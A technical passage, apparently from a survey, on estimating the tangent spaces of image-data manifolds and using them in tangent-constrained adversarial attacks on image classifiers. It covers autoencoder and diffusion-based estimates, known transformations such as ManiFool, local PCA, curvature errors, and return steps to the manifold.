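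The method uses these tangent spaces throughout adversarial training, so it computes them once beforehand and stores them. Storing the full projection matrices for CIFAR-10 would take about 1.9 terabytes in single precision. The paper recommends storing two thin matrices per image instead, which reduces the total to about 157 gigabytes. An orthonormal basis would halve that. Storing the tangent spaces rules out randomly cropping or flipping the training images, because each stored basis fits only the unaltered image.

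### Errors in the decoder's tangent space

All of these procedures find the tangent space of the decoder's output surface, which may differ from that of the real image manifold. One source of error is the number of latent dimensions, k. If k is too small, the decoder cannot reproduce every way in which images vary, and the missing directions are wrongly assigned to the normal space. If k is too large, the estimated tangent space includes directions in which real images do not vary, and the attacker can exploit them.

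An autoencoder can reconstruct the data well even when its estimated tangent space includes normal directions. Suppose the data lie on a circle in the plane and the autoencoder has two latent numbers. The encoder and decoder can both copy their input, which reconstructs every point perfectly. The estimated tangent space is then the whole plane, including the normal direction. The two singular values of the decoder's Jacobian are equal, so the error can't be detected from them either.

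Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the dimension. Their ImageNet autoencoder has 3,584 latent numbers, although they trained it on only two classes, goldfish and white sharks. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of ImageNet's dimension is 43. Even if the true dimension were several times that, most of the autoencoder's 3,584 directions would be spurious. However, *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* reports slightly better classifiers with 128 latent numbers than with 64, and suggests that the larger autoencoder estimates the tangent space more accurately. This is weak evidence, because clean accuracy rose only from 83.1 to 83.5 per cent and the experiment had no true tangent space for comparison.

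Another problem is that the formula for P fails when J does not have full column rank, because JᵀJ then has no inverse. J lacks full column rank if the decoder ignores a latent number or if two latent numbers have the same effect. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) requires full column rank for the same reason when it uses a generator's Jacobian to measure distances in latent space.

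With finite differences, rounding can make two identical directions look different. Suppose two latent numbers both change an image by (1, 0, 0), but rounding turns the second difference into (1, 0, 0.00001). Orthonormalising the pair gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the second vector comes entirely from the rounding error. The sampling variant has a similar weakness, because the first principal component has length 1 even if the images hardly vary. Dropping the weakest singular directions, as in the previous section, guards against this if the attacker computes them from the unnormalised differences.

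Many decoders also have kinks because they use ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a. Shamir and colleagues point out that such a decoder produces a surface made of flat pieces, each with a well-defined basis. The tangent space jumps where two pieces meet. For example, the decoder D(z) = (z, max(0, z)) has a tangent that is horizontal for negative z and rises at 45 degrees for positive z. At z = −0.01, a nudge of 0.05 crosses the kink and gives a direction of about 39 degrees, which does not match the tangent on either side. A nudge of 0.005 gives the correct horizontal direction but does not detect the nearby bend. Replacing each ReLU with the smooth function ln(1 + exp(βa))/β removes the jumps. A large β keeps the output close to that of the original decoder, but the surface still bends sharply near the old kinks.

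### The gap between an image and its reconstruction

Even a perfect Jacobian describes the decoder's surface at the reconstruction x′, while the attack starts at the original image x. Shamir and colleagues use the tangent space at x′ for both points because they consider the two close. Their reported distances make this doubtful for photographs. The table compares the average l2 distance between an image and its reconstruction with the average length of their successful tangent-constrained attacks.

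| Dataset | Latent numbers | Reconstruction gap | Tangent-constrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 2.1 | 3.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 7.88 | 1.87 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 38.8 | 0.85 |

On CIFAR-10, the tangent space is computed at a point about four times as far from the original image as the attack moves it. On ImageNet, the point is about 46 times as far. On MNIST, the tangent-constrained attack moves the image by more than the distance to that point, although this distance is still slightly above the limit of 2 that Shamir and colleagues set for ordinary PGD.

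These distances are hard to reconcile with the paper's mean squared errors, which are 0.00003 for MNIST and 0.0001 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If those errors are averages over pixel values, the distances should be at most about 0.15 for MNIST, 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 3.9 for ImageNet. The two sets of figures would agree if the mean squared errors had also been divided by 100 to 200, which could be the number of images in a batch. If the smaller distances are correct, the reconstruction is still farther from the original image than the adversarial example is on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10.

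A large gap matters because the lost detail also changes the tangent directions. When a sharp vertical edge moves one pixel to the right, only one pixel changes in each row. If the reconstruction blurs the edge evenly over five pixels, the same movement changes five pixels in each row, each by a fifth as much. The two tangent vectors are then about 63 degrees apart.

Starting the attack at x′ would remove the mismatch, but it would test the classifier on a blurred image. A larger latent code would probably reduce the blur but could add spurious directions.

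### The score of a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and denoises it in many small steps. The model has no short latent code to nudge, because the noise has as many values as the image. It does learn the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images:

score(x) = ∇ ln p_σ(x),

where p_σ is the density of images after adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The noise is necessary because images on a thin surface have no density in pixel space. As σ approaches zero, the length of the score grows without limit, a difficulty that *Improving the Euclidean Diffusion Generation of Manifold Data* (2025) sets out to reduce.

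A simple case shows how the score reveals the tangent space. Suppose the data lie along the horizontal axis of a plane, with a standard normal distribution. After the addition of noise,

score(x₁, x₂) = ( −x₁/(1 + σ²), −x₂/σ² ).

For σ = 0.1, the Jacobian of the score multiplies a horizontal vector by −0.99 and a vertical vector by −100. The score also points mostly normal to the manifold. *TCFG* (2025), a paper on steering image generation, cites a proof that the ratio of the score's tangent part to its normal part tends to zero as the noise vanishes.

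Saito and Matsubara (2025) use this contrast in *Be Tangential to Manifold* to define the tangent and normal spaces. They take the singular value decomposition of the score's Jacobian and assign directions with small singular values to the tangent space and those with large ones to the normal space. The division is clear only if there is a gap between the small and large values. In the example, raising σ to 1 changes the two factors to −0.5 and −1, so the gap almost disappears. Saito and Matsubara nevertheless use moderately noisy images, for which the gap is less sharp. The tangent space they obtain is that of the manifold of noisy images, which may differ from the manifold of clean ones.

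Power iteration finds the directions with the largest singular values first. For the score's Jacobian these are normal directions, but for the denoiser's Jacobian they are tangent directions. An ideal denoiser returns the average of all clean images that could have produced a noisy image x, which equals x + σ² score(x). In the example with σ = 0.1, the denoiser's Jacobian multiplies horizontal vectors by 0.99 and vertical ones by 0, so it is almost exactly the tangent projector.

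*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) uses a known identity: the Jacobian J of an ideal denoiser at a noisy image x is proportional to the covariance of the clean images that could have produced x. When the noise is small, those images differ mainly along the manifold, so the leading eigenvectors of J approximately span the tangent space. The paper finds these eigenvectors by running power iteration on several vectors at once. It estimates the product Jv for each vector v by denoising x with and without a small push along v, which requires only forward passes. Finding ten directions in ten rounds takes about 100 passes.

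Unlike the overlarge autoencoder on the circle, a denoiser can't succeed by copying its input, because that would leave the noise in place. Training therefore penalises it for keeping normal directions. Low denoising error still doesn't guarantee a good tangent estimate. Graikos and colleagues compared three ImageNet models with almost indistinguishable denoising errors and found larger leading eigenvalues in the better image generators. All three models work on a compressed version of the image, so to use their eigenvectors as pixel perturbations, an attacker would have to pass them through another decoder, with its own reconstruction gap.

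Saito and Matsubara also offer a way to avoid choosing a dimension. If B is the score's Jacobian, they replace a vector a with

(I + λBᵀB)⁻¹ a,

which shrinks each component according to its singular value. With their λ of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the tangent part of a vector in the example keeps 91 per cent of its length and the normal part 0.1 per cent. They solve this equation only roughly, with one conjugate gradient step that takes four extra score evaluations. Their aim was to stop text prompts from pushing generated images off the manifold, but an attacker could apply the same formula to a classifier's gradient.

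### Principal components of nearby generated images

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoEdit*, avoid the Jacobian by treating the entire generation process as a decoder. Let Φ be the function that turns initial noise z into an image through a fixed sequence of denoising steps with no further randomness. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Generate the starting image x = Φ(z).
2. Draw N random noise vectors ξᵢ and generate the images Φ(z + τξᵢ), where τ is a small number.
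3. Subtract x from each of these images.
4. Find the principal components of the differences, and use the first k as the basis U.

The method relies on the generator mapping almost any noise to an image close to the manifold. Small random changes to the noise should therefore change the image mainly in tangent directions.

The paper proves a bound for the case where k is no larger than the manifold's true dimension. Let θ be the largest angle between any direction in the span of k differences and the true tangent space. Then, for sufficiently small τ and ρ,

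sin θ ≤ ( Lρ‖Ξ‖ + Cκτ‖Ξ‖² + C′τ²‖Ξ‖³ ) / s_min.

Here ρ is the greatest distance from a generated image to the manifold, κ measures the manifold's curvature, and Ξ is the matrix of the noise vectors ξᵢ. L, C and C′ are constants. The denominator s_min is the smallest singular value of the matrix that describes how the noise vectors move the image along the manifold. The first term comes from imperfect generation, the second comes from curvature, as in the finite difference on the circle, and the third is the remaining higher-order error. The bound is large if some combination of the noise vectors barely moves the image along the manifold.

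The bound limits how far the estimated directions can stray from the tangent space but does not ensure that they cover all of it, so an attack confined to them could miss a stronger tangent perturbation. The bound is also hard to convert into an angle for a real model because its constants are unknown. The default τ of 0.2 adds noise a fifth as strong as the original, which may not be small enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem also concerns the span of k raw differences, while the algorithm uses the leading principal components of N centred ones. In a test on data along a parabola, where the true tangent is known, the estimate was closer to the tangent than one from the denoiser's Jacobian.

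The method is slow when many directions are needed. Because step 4 subtracts the average difference, N noise changes give at most N − 1 directions. On one graphics processor, Zhang and colleagues needed 8.4 seconds for ten changes and 18.9 seconds for 20, compared with 20.4 seconds to set up an earlier Jacobian-based editing method. At the same rate, 150 directions would take more than two minutes per image.

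GeoEdit also needs the noise z that produces the starting image. For a test photograph, the attacker would have to run the generator backwards to find z, which may not reproduce the photograph exactly. When Saito and Matsubara ran the image generator Stable Diffusion backwards and then forwards, starting from a partly noised image, the mean squared error ranged from about 0.0002 to 0.002 across four sets of images.

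### Diffusion-based tangent spaces in attacks

Saito and Matsubara use their tangent directions to interpolate between images and to correct prompt guidance, and Zhang and colleagues use theirs to edit images. Neither paper attacks a classifier, but one of the editing experiments closely resembles a tangent-constrained attack. It takes the gradient of a score for how well an image matches a text prompt, projects it onto the estimated tangent space and moves the image along the result. Replacing the matching score with a classifier's loss would make this an attack.

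*DPAC* (2025) projects adversarial gradients onto a tangent space defined by a diffusion model's score. It does this during image generation, so it steers sampling instead of perturbing a given test image. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the projection gave the same attack success rate with a better FID, which measures how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones.

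Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, alter several intermediate stages of denoising and confine the search to the manifold's tangent space. They report that their attack transfers 10 to 20 per cent better to normally trained classifiers. The method also changes how the model guides generation and keeps the image's statistics close to the original's, so the gain cannot be credited to the tangent constraint alone.

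An attacker may not need an explicit basis. Liu and colleagues clean the perturbed image with a denoising network. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original pixels is then the classifier's gradient multiplied by the transpose of the denoiser's Jacobian. For an ideal denoiser at low noise, this is close to Pg, and computing it takes only one backward pass. An l2 attack could use this gradient without taking its sign as Liu and colleagues do.

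## Finding the tangent space from known transformations or neighbouring images

An attacker can find some tangent directions without a trained network. Shifting, rotating or slightly resizing a handwritten digit gives another handwritten digit, and a short formula describes the change. The tangent vector for each such transformation is the derivative of the image with respect to the amount of shift, rotation or resizing. For variation that has no formula, an attacker can estimate tangent directions by comparing the image with similar ones in the dataset.

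### Derivatives of known transformations

In *Tangent Prop*, from the early 1990s, Simard, Victorri and colleagues computed tangent vectors by finite differences. They rotated a digit by a tiny angle, interpolated the brightness at each pixel, subtracted the original image and divided the result by the angle. *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1998) gives exact formulas by treating the image as a smooth function f(x, y) of horizontal and vertical position. For the transformations that leave the centre of the image in place, the origin is at that centre.

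| Transformation | Tangent vector |
|---|---|
| Horizontal shift | ∂f/∂x |
| Vertical shift | ∂f/∂y |
| Rotation | y ∂f/∂x − x ∂f/∂y |
| Scaling | x ∂f/∂x + y ∂f/∂y |
| Stretching one axis while squeezing the other | x ∂f/∂x − y ∂f/∂y |
| The same along the diagonals | y ∂f/∂x + x ∂f/∂y |
| Thickening of strokes | length of the gradient of f |

A small transformation that combines several of these corresponds to a weighted sum of their tangent vectors, so the seven vectors span a subspace of at most seven dimensions.

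For example, a 3-by-3 image of a horizontal bar has pixels at x and y equal to −1, 0 and 1, with brightness f = exp(−y²). The middle row has brightness 1 and the other two rows about 0.37. Brightness does not change along the bar, so ∂f/∂x is zero and the rotation formula gives the tangent vector 2xy exp(−y²). Its value is 0.74 at the upper right and lower left corners, −0.74 at the other two corners and zero elsewhere. Adding a small multiple of this tangent vector to the image tilts the bar anticlockwise. The table compares the true rotation with the tangent approximation for three of the pixels.

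| Pixel | Start | 10°, true | 10°, tangent | 45°, true | 45°, tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Upper left | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.21 |
| Middle right | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The approximation is good at 10 degrees, but at 45 degrees it gives one pixel an impossible negative brightness and does not fade the old end of the bar at all.

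A stored image is a grid of separate values, so it must be smoothed before it can be differentiated. Simard and colleagues blur the image with a Gaussian and differentiate the Gaussian, which has a known formula. More blur makes the linear approximation hold for larger transformations but removes detail. The tangent vectors then belong to the blurred image, not exactly to the original, which is a milder version of the reconstruction gap in autoencoders.

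These vectors had two early uses, one in classification and one in training. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, Simard, Le Cun and Denker measured how different two digits are by the shortest distance between their tangent planes. On digits from US mail, a classifier that copied the label of the nearest stored example had an error rate of 2.6 per cent with this tangent distance and 5.9 per cent with Euclidean distance. Removing the thickness vector raised the tangent-distance error to 3.3 per cent, so thickness accounts for a good deal of how people's digits differ. The other use, tangent propagation, trains a network with a penalty on the derivative of its output along each tangent vector, whereas a tangent-constrained attack looks for the tangent direction in which the output changes fastest.

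There is some disagreement about how large a transformation a tangent vector can approximate well. Ghosh and Thiery (2021), in *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, warn that the linear approximation of a shift is poor unless the shift is extremely small. In the digit experiments, however, the tangent distance between a 16-by-16 image and its shifted copy stayed very small for shifts of up to two pixels. It helped that the images were blurry and that both had tangent planes, so each plane had to cover only about half of the shift. An attacker who adds a tangent vector to a sharp photograph has neither advantage.

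### ManiFool

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, use tangent vectors of this kind to search for a small transformation that changes a classifier's answer. Their algorithm, ManiFool, repeats four steps until the label changes:

1. Compute the gradient g of the gap between the score of the original class and that of a rival class.
2. Compute u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg, where the columns of J are the derivatives of the current image with respect to the transformation's parameters.
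3. Rescale u and add a fraction of the previous step, which makes the search less likely to stall.
4. Transform the image by the amounts in u.

The first two steps are the pixel-limit solution derived earlier, with a minus sign because the attacker wants to close the gap. Adding Ju to the image would move it along −Pg, but ManiFool applies the actual rotation, shift or scaling, so the result is a transformed copy of the original, apart from interpolation errors. It runs once for each of the most likely rival classes and keeps the smallest transformation, measured by the length of the path through pixel space divided by the length of the image vector.

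ManiFool follows a gradient that gives only local guidance, so it could miss a smaller transformation elsewhere. To check this, Kanbak and colleagues compared it on 1,000 MNIST images with Manitest, an older method that searches outwards over a grid of transformations until the label changes. ManiFool's transformations were on average between 1 and 9 per cent larger than Manitest's. With three or four parameters, ManiFool took about 3 to 6 seconds per image, while Manitest took 24 to 35. The projected gradient therefore leads close to the smallest transformation that changes the label, at least for one small network and up to four parameters. Allowing more directions also made the attack easier, as the average size of the transformation fell from 1.68 for shifts alone to 1.26 for shifts, rotations and scalings together.

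The method also works on ImageNet, where one barely visible transformation made the network AlexNet label a horse as a basset hound. In tests on 5,000 images, fooling deeper networks took larger transformations than fooling shallower ones of the same design. On CIFAR-10, one extra epoch of training on ManiFool's images raised the average transformation size needed to fool the network from 1.13 to 1.78, while training on randomly transformed images raised it to 1.55.

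Ghosh and Thiery point out that shifts, rotations and scalings explore far fewer dimensions than the data manifold has, so they cover only a small part of its tangent space. None of the formulas in the table describes a bird turning its head or a change in the light on it, so a classifier that resists ManiFool may still fail along those directions.

### A dataset with exact tangents

Stutz, Hein and Schiele built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and applied 112 random transformations to each, which gave 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each transformation has six parameters: two for position, two for shear, one for scale and one for rotation. Rotations go up to 90 degrees either way, and scale ranges from 0.75 to 1.15. According to *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, the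 code combines the six numbers into one matrix and resamples the letter accordingly. Each operation is differentiable, so the whole process is a decoder that needs no training.

In FONTS, the font and letter are discrete and only the six transformation parameters vary continuously, so each combination of font and letter has its own surface of at most six dimensions. Automatic differentiation gives the surface's tangent vectors without the errors of a learned decoder, which makes FONTS well suited to testing other estimates of them.

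Even here J can lack full column rank. A small rotation of an upright, unsheared letter moves each point sideways in proportion to its height and vertically in proportion to its horizontal position. Two small shears together produce the same movement, so the derivative image for rotation is a weighted sum of the two derivative images for shear, and the six columns of J span only five dimensions.

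### Nearest neighbours and local principal components

Handwriting comes without a list of parameters. For EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters in the same format as MNIST, Stutz and colleagues estimated the manifold from neighbouring images. Given a test image x and its adversarial version x + δ, they found the 50 training images nearest to the adversarial version and subtracted x from each. These differences form the columns of a matrix X with 784 rows. They then solved the least-squares problem

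minimise ‖Xβ − δ‖²

over lists β of 50 weights. The fitted vector Xβ is the estimated tangent part of δ, and the remainder is the normal part. If the 50 differences are independent, this is the usual tangent projector with X in place of J.

Stutz and colleagues call the approximation crude. It assigns up to 50 dimensions to every image regardless of the true number, and it includes a direction in full even if the neighbours barely vary along it. Suppose two neighbours differ from x by (1, 0, 0.1) and (−1, 0, 0.1). The span of these differences includes (0, 0, 1), although the 0.1 may be only noise or curvature. Stutz and colleagues also tried subtracting the neighbours' mean instead of x, which would remove that direction in this example, and they reached the same conclusions about their attacks.

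Local principal component analysis also discards weak directions:

1. Choose the training images near x, either a fixed number of them or all those within some radius.
2. Subtract their mean from each.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix.
4. Keep the k directions with the largest singular values as the basis U.

The neighbourhood must be large enough that the images vary more along the manifold than they do from noise, but small enough to be nearly flat. For example, suppose points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in both coordinates. Points from within 0.1 of x along the circle have a standard deviation of about 0.12 along the tangent and 0.10 across it, so a tangent estimated from a handful of them has an almost random direction. Within 0.5, the standard deviations are about 0.31 and 0.11, and the tangent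 is easy to identify. If the neighbourhood includes the whole circle, the spread is the same in every direction and the method can't find a tangent.

Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, bound the angle between the estimated and true tangent spaces. In simplified form, their bound has a denominator of

Δ = r²/(k + 2) − Kr⁴/(2(k + 2)²(k + 4)) − σ²(√k + √(n − k)),

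where r is the radius of the neighbourhood, K measures curvature, σ is the noise in each pixel and n is the number of pixels. The first term is the variation along the tangent space, and the other two are the disturbances from curvature and noise. When Δ is close to zero the bound is useless. For a ten-dimensional manifold in MNIST's pixel space, r has to exceed about 19σ before the first term outweighs the noise. As r grows further, the curvature term catches up, because it grows with r⁴.

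No radius works if the noise term is larger than (k + 4)/(2K), because the first two terms together never exceed that value and so Δ can't be positive. Kaslovsky and Meyer call this limit a geometric uncertainty principle. Below the limit, they choose the radius separately at each point by minimising the bound, since noise and curvature may vary across the manifold.

A large neighbourhood also helps when data are sparse. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of neighbours, and that number grows in proportion to rᵏ. On a ten-dimensional manifold, halving the radius to reduce the effect of curvature leaves about one neighbour in 1,024.

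### Smooth vector fields over the whole dataset

A different approach estimates the tangent directions at all the images together. Mahler and colleagues do this with diffusion maps, which find smooth functions on a dataset, and the spectral exterior calculus, which turns these functions into vector fields. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point of the manifold. The procedure, somewhat simplified, is as follows:

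1. Link the images in a network, giving nearby pairs a large weight and distant pairs almost none. Measure each distance relative to the typical spacing of images in that region, so that sparse regions stay connected.
2. Find the functions on the dataset that change least between strongly linked images. These are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights, the graph Laplacian.
3. Form candidate vector fields by multiplying the gradient of one smooth function by another smooth function.
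4. Find the weighted sums of candidates with the least divergence and curl for their overall size. Divergence measures how much a field spreads out, and curl how much it swirls. This step is a generalised eigenvalue problem, like the one for attacks with a zero gradient.
5. Compute how fast each pixel's brightness changes along each of these fields. The rates form a tangent vector in pixel space.
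6. At the starting image, orthonormalise the vectors from the smoothest few fields to get U.

On a noiseless circle with angle θ, the smoothest functions after the constant one are cos θ and sin θ. The fields cos θ ∇(sin θ) and −sin θ ∇(cos θ) have speeds cos²θ and sin²θ around the circle. Their sum has speed 1 everywhere and is the smoothest possible field. Along it, the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) change at the rate (−sin θ, cos θ), which is the Jacobian column of the circle's decoder.

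Noise has less influence because it differs from one image to the next. A function that varied with the noise would change sharply between neighbouring images, so it would not be among the smoothest.

Mahler and colleagues compared the global method with local principal components on points near a circle, where density and noise varied from place to place. With 20, 40 or 60 neighbours, the local method recovered the tangent in the clean parts but not in the noisy part, while the smoothest vector field from the global method followed the circle throughout. The local estimates were even worse when they embedded the circle in four dimensions and used 10, 20 or 30 neighbours.

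They show the results as arrows and give no angular errors, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The local method also used a fixed number of neighbours, and might have done better with the adaptive radius of Kaslovsky and Meyer. Later work does find a similar advantage. Kohli (2025), in *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization*, directly orthonormalises the gradients of the smoothest functions at each point, and reports estimates significantly more robust to noise than those of local principal components. The paper also gives a theoretical reason, which is that in a thin tube around a manifold, the smoothest functions have gradients closely aligned with the tangent space, and functions that vary strongly in normal directions come much later in the ordering.

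Fields that are smooth over the whole manifold can form a poor basis for the tangent space at individual points. They are perpendicular only on average over the dataset, so at a particular image two of them may be nearly parallel, or one may be zero. On an ordinary sphere, every smooth tangent field is zero somewhere. An attacker may therefore need more fields than the manifold has dimensions, though Mahler and colleagues note that twice as many are always enough. For their own attack, they used the two smoothest fields and checked by eye that these followed the manifold.

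### How many images these methods need

That attack used computer-rendered images of vehicles, viewed from every whole degree around the vehicle at each of 45 heights. This gives 16,200 viewpoints for a two-dimensional manifold. Ten parameters would require ten billion images, even with only ten values each.

Datasets of ordinary photographs are far sparser than this. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Even at 13 dimensions, the lowest of Pope and colleagues' estimates, a grid of 5,000 images would have fewer than two values per direction. The nearest neighbour of a bird photograph is probably another bird against a similar background, and the difference between the two images is a long jump across the manifold rather than a tangent vector. Mahler and colleagues acknowledge that a class of real images typically has no continuously varying parameters and that their tools need more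 work to handle such data.

Sharing information between distant parts of the manifold can reduce the number of images needed. *Non-Local Manifold Tangent Learning* (Bengio and Monperrus, 2004) argues that purely local methods need a number of examples that grows rapidly with the manifold's dimension. Bengio and Monperrus trained a function to predict the tangent plane at any position. On rotated handwritten characters, it generalised very far from its training images, where a local method failed. Rotation suits this approach because one formula gives its tangent vector for every image.

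## Curvature and the return to the manifold

A tangent step leaves a sphere of any dimension just as it leaves the unit circle. If the sphere has radius R, a step of length t in the tangent plane ends √(R² + t²) from the centre, so its distance from the sphere is

√(R² + t²) − R ≈ t²/(2R).

For R = 1, this distance is 0.005 at t = 0.1 and 0.41 at t = 1. A step ten times as long therefore ends more than 80 times as far from the sphere.

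For other smooth manifolds, the reach takes the place of the radius. The reach is the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has exactly one nearest point on it. It is small if the manifold bends sharply or if two parts of it come close together. *Fitting a manifold to data in the presence of large noise* (2023) restates the classical bound that a point of the manifold at distance d from x lies at most d²/(2τ) from the tangent plane at x. Nobody knows the reach of the manifold of photographs, so the formula shows how quickly the error grows with d but not how large it is for a real image.

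The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, with radii 1 and 1.3, show how serious the error can be. A tangent step of length about 0.83 from the inner sphere ends on the outer one, because 1 + 0.83² ≈ 1.3². The attacker has moved only in a tangent direction but has still produced a member of the other class.

### Long steps and false successes

Tangent-constrained attacks often need long steps, which increase the curvature error. The first-order gain of a tangent step is its length times ‖Pg‖. If Pg is a tenth as long as g, a tangent step must be ten times as long as an ordinary step to achieve the same gain. Its curvature error is then about 100 times that of a tangent step of the ordinary length. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues allowed their tangent-constrained attack six times the length they allowed ordinary PGD, which permits about 36 times the curvature error.

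Leaving the manifold can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Suppose the loss near the point (1, 0) on the unit circle is 10x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is (10, 1), so the normal component is ten times the tangent component. The table compares the gain in loss after a tangent step with the gain after the attacker returns the point to the circle by dividing it by its length.

| Step length | Gain on the tangent line | Gain after returning to the circle |
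|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | −0.134 |

The circle bends away from the direction in which the loss rises steeply. For steps longer than about 0.2, the bend lowers the loss by more than the movement along the tangent raises it. With a gradient of (−10, 1), the bend would help the attacker instead, and a step of 0.2 would raise the loss by 0.39 after the return to the circle. An attack without a return step can therefore find an error that disappears on the manifold, or miss one that exists there.

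### Many short steps

An attacker can replace a long step with many short ones and compute a new tangent space after each. This reduces the error but does not remove it, because on a circle every tangent step leads outwards. The next table shows the results for an attacker who travels a total length of 1 from a point on the unit circle.

| Method | Distance from the circle | Angle reached, in radians |
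|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.414 | 0.79 |
| Ten steps, new tangent each time | 0.049 | 0.98 |
| Ten steps, original tangent, return after each | 0 | 0.85 |
| Ten steps, new tangent and return after each | 0 | 1.00 |

With 100 steps and no return, the final distance would be 0.005.

Recomputing the tangent space at each step can take a lot of computation. The ImageNet autoencoder of Shamir and colleagues needs 3,585 decoder passes for each tangent space, so an attack of 1,000 steps would need about 3.6 million passes per image. A network trained with the method of *Riemannian Metric Matching for Scalable Geometric Modeling of Distributions* (2026) would need much less computation, since it estimates the tangent projector in a single forward pass. A point off the manifold also has no tangent space of its own, so the attacker has to use the tangent space at a nearby point on the manifold, and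 finding that point already amounts to a return step.

### Requirements for a return step

Mathematicians who optimise functions on manifolds call a tangent step followed by a return a retraction. Alberti, Hertrich and colleagues (2023), in *Manifold Learning by Mixture Models of VAEs for Inverse Problems*, give the standard definition. A retraction at x takes a tangent vector h to a point R(h) on the manifold, with R(0) = x and

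R(h) ≈ x + h

to first order for small h. The first condition means that a step of length zero leaves the image alone. The second means that the return does not undo or redirect a short step. Dividing x + h by its length satisfies both conditions on the unit circle.

Alberti and colleagues also adjust the step length. They take a step, return to the manifold and check the result. If it is worse, they halve the step and try again, and after a success they make the next step one and a half times as long. In the circle example, an attacker using this rule would reject the step of 0.3 and accept one of 0.15, which gains 0.038.

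A return step can push the perturbation past a limit on pixel distance, and the usual repair, scaling the perturbation down, takes the image off the manifold again. For example, if an attacker on the unit circle moves through an angle of 1 radian and then halves the perturbation, the result is the midpoint of the chord between the original and perturbed points, which is 0.12 inside the circle. Shortening the last tangent step and repeating the return is safer.

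### Rescaling to a sphere

Gilmer and colleagues had the easiest case, because they knew the manifold exactly. In their experiment, often called Adversarial Spheres, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. They attacked it with up to 1,000 PGD steps of size 0.01 and never computed a tangent projector. Each gradient step includes a component normal to the sphere, but rescaling the point to its original radius removes that component, so for short steps the result is nearly the same as projecting onto the tangent space first.

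The rescaling uses the point's true class, which matters when two manifolds are close. After a tangent step longer than 0.57, a point from the inner sphere is closer to the outer sphere, so returning it to the nearest data point would change its true label.

The nearest errors this attack found were only 0.18 away on average, which Gilmer and colleagues explain with a theorem that holds for every classifier of these spheres. If a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error is at most of the order of

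Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With n = 500, an accuracy of 99 per cent gives about 0.10, and even one error in ten million points gives only about 0.23. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single round cap, but a cap that covers 1 per cent of the surface still extends almost to the equator.

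The theorem allows for a classifier that makes no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, so they could determine whether it made any errors by checking 500 coefficients. When they trained it on unlimited data, every coefficient was in the correct range. After training on one million points, 325 coefficients were outside it, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points.

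Real images may behave differently. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains about 1 per cent of the images but whose average distance from the images is 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A better classifier could therefore have the same error rate on MNIST with its errors farther from the images.

### Encoding and decoding

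For a learned manifold, the attacker can encode the point x + h and decode the result:

R(h) = D(E(x + h)),

where E is the encoder and D the decoder. Alberti and colleagues prove that this is a retraction if encoding a decoded image always recovers its latent code. They build their networks from invertible layers so that this holds exactly.

An ordinary autoencoder has no such guarantee, so its reconstruction error adds to the perturbation. If the gap Shamir and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 is right, encoding and decoding would move an image about four times as far as their tangent-constrained attack did. *Hard-label Manifolds* (2021) describes this problem in ImageNet attacks that search through an autoencoder. The images stay on the learned manifold, but they are heavily distorted because it is such a crude approximation.

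Even a perfect encoder and decoder may not return a point to the nearest place on the manifold. For example, the parabola of points (z, z²) has a perfect encoder that keeps only the first coordinate. After a tangent step from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the encoder and decoder return the point to (2, 4), a distance of 1, although the parabola passes within 0.26 of (2, 3). This map is still a valid retraction, because the returned point and the nearest point agree to first order for short steps.

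Alberti and colleagues offer a second version that never encodes a point off the manifold:

R(h) = D( E(x) + (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀh ).

An attacker can return to the manifold by converting the tangent vector into a latent change and decoding the new code. This suits the attacker better than encoding and decoding the perturbed image, since an encoder trained only on real images may behave unpredictably on anything else. After the first step, the attacker can keep the latent code and stop using the encoder.

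A slower option is to search for the latent code whose decoded image is closest to the perturbed one. *Invert and Defend* (2019) describes the same operation in Defense-GAN, a defence that replaces each incoming image with the closest one its generator can produce, then classifies the replacement. If the attacker uses the defender's generator for the return step, Defense-GAN should leave the adversarial image almost unchanged.

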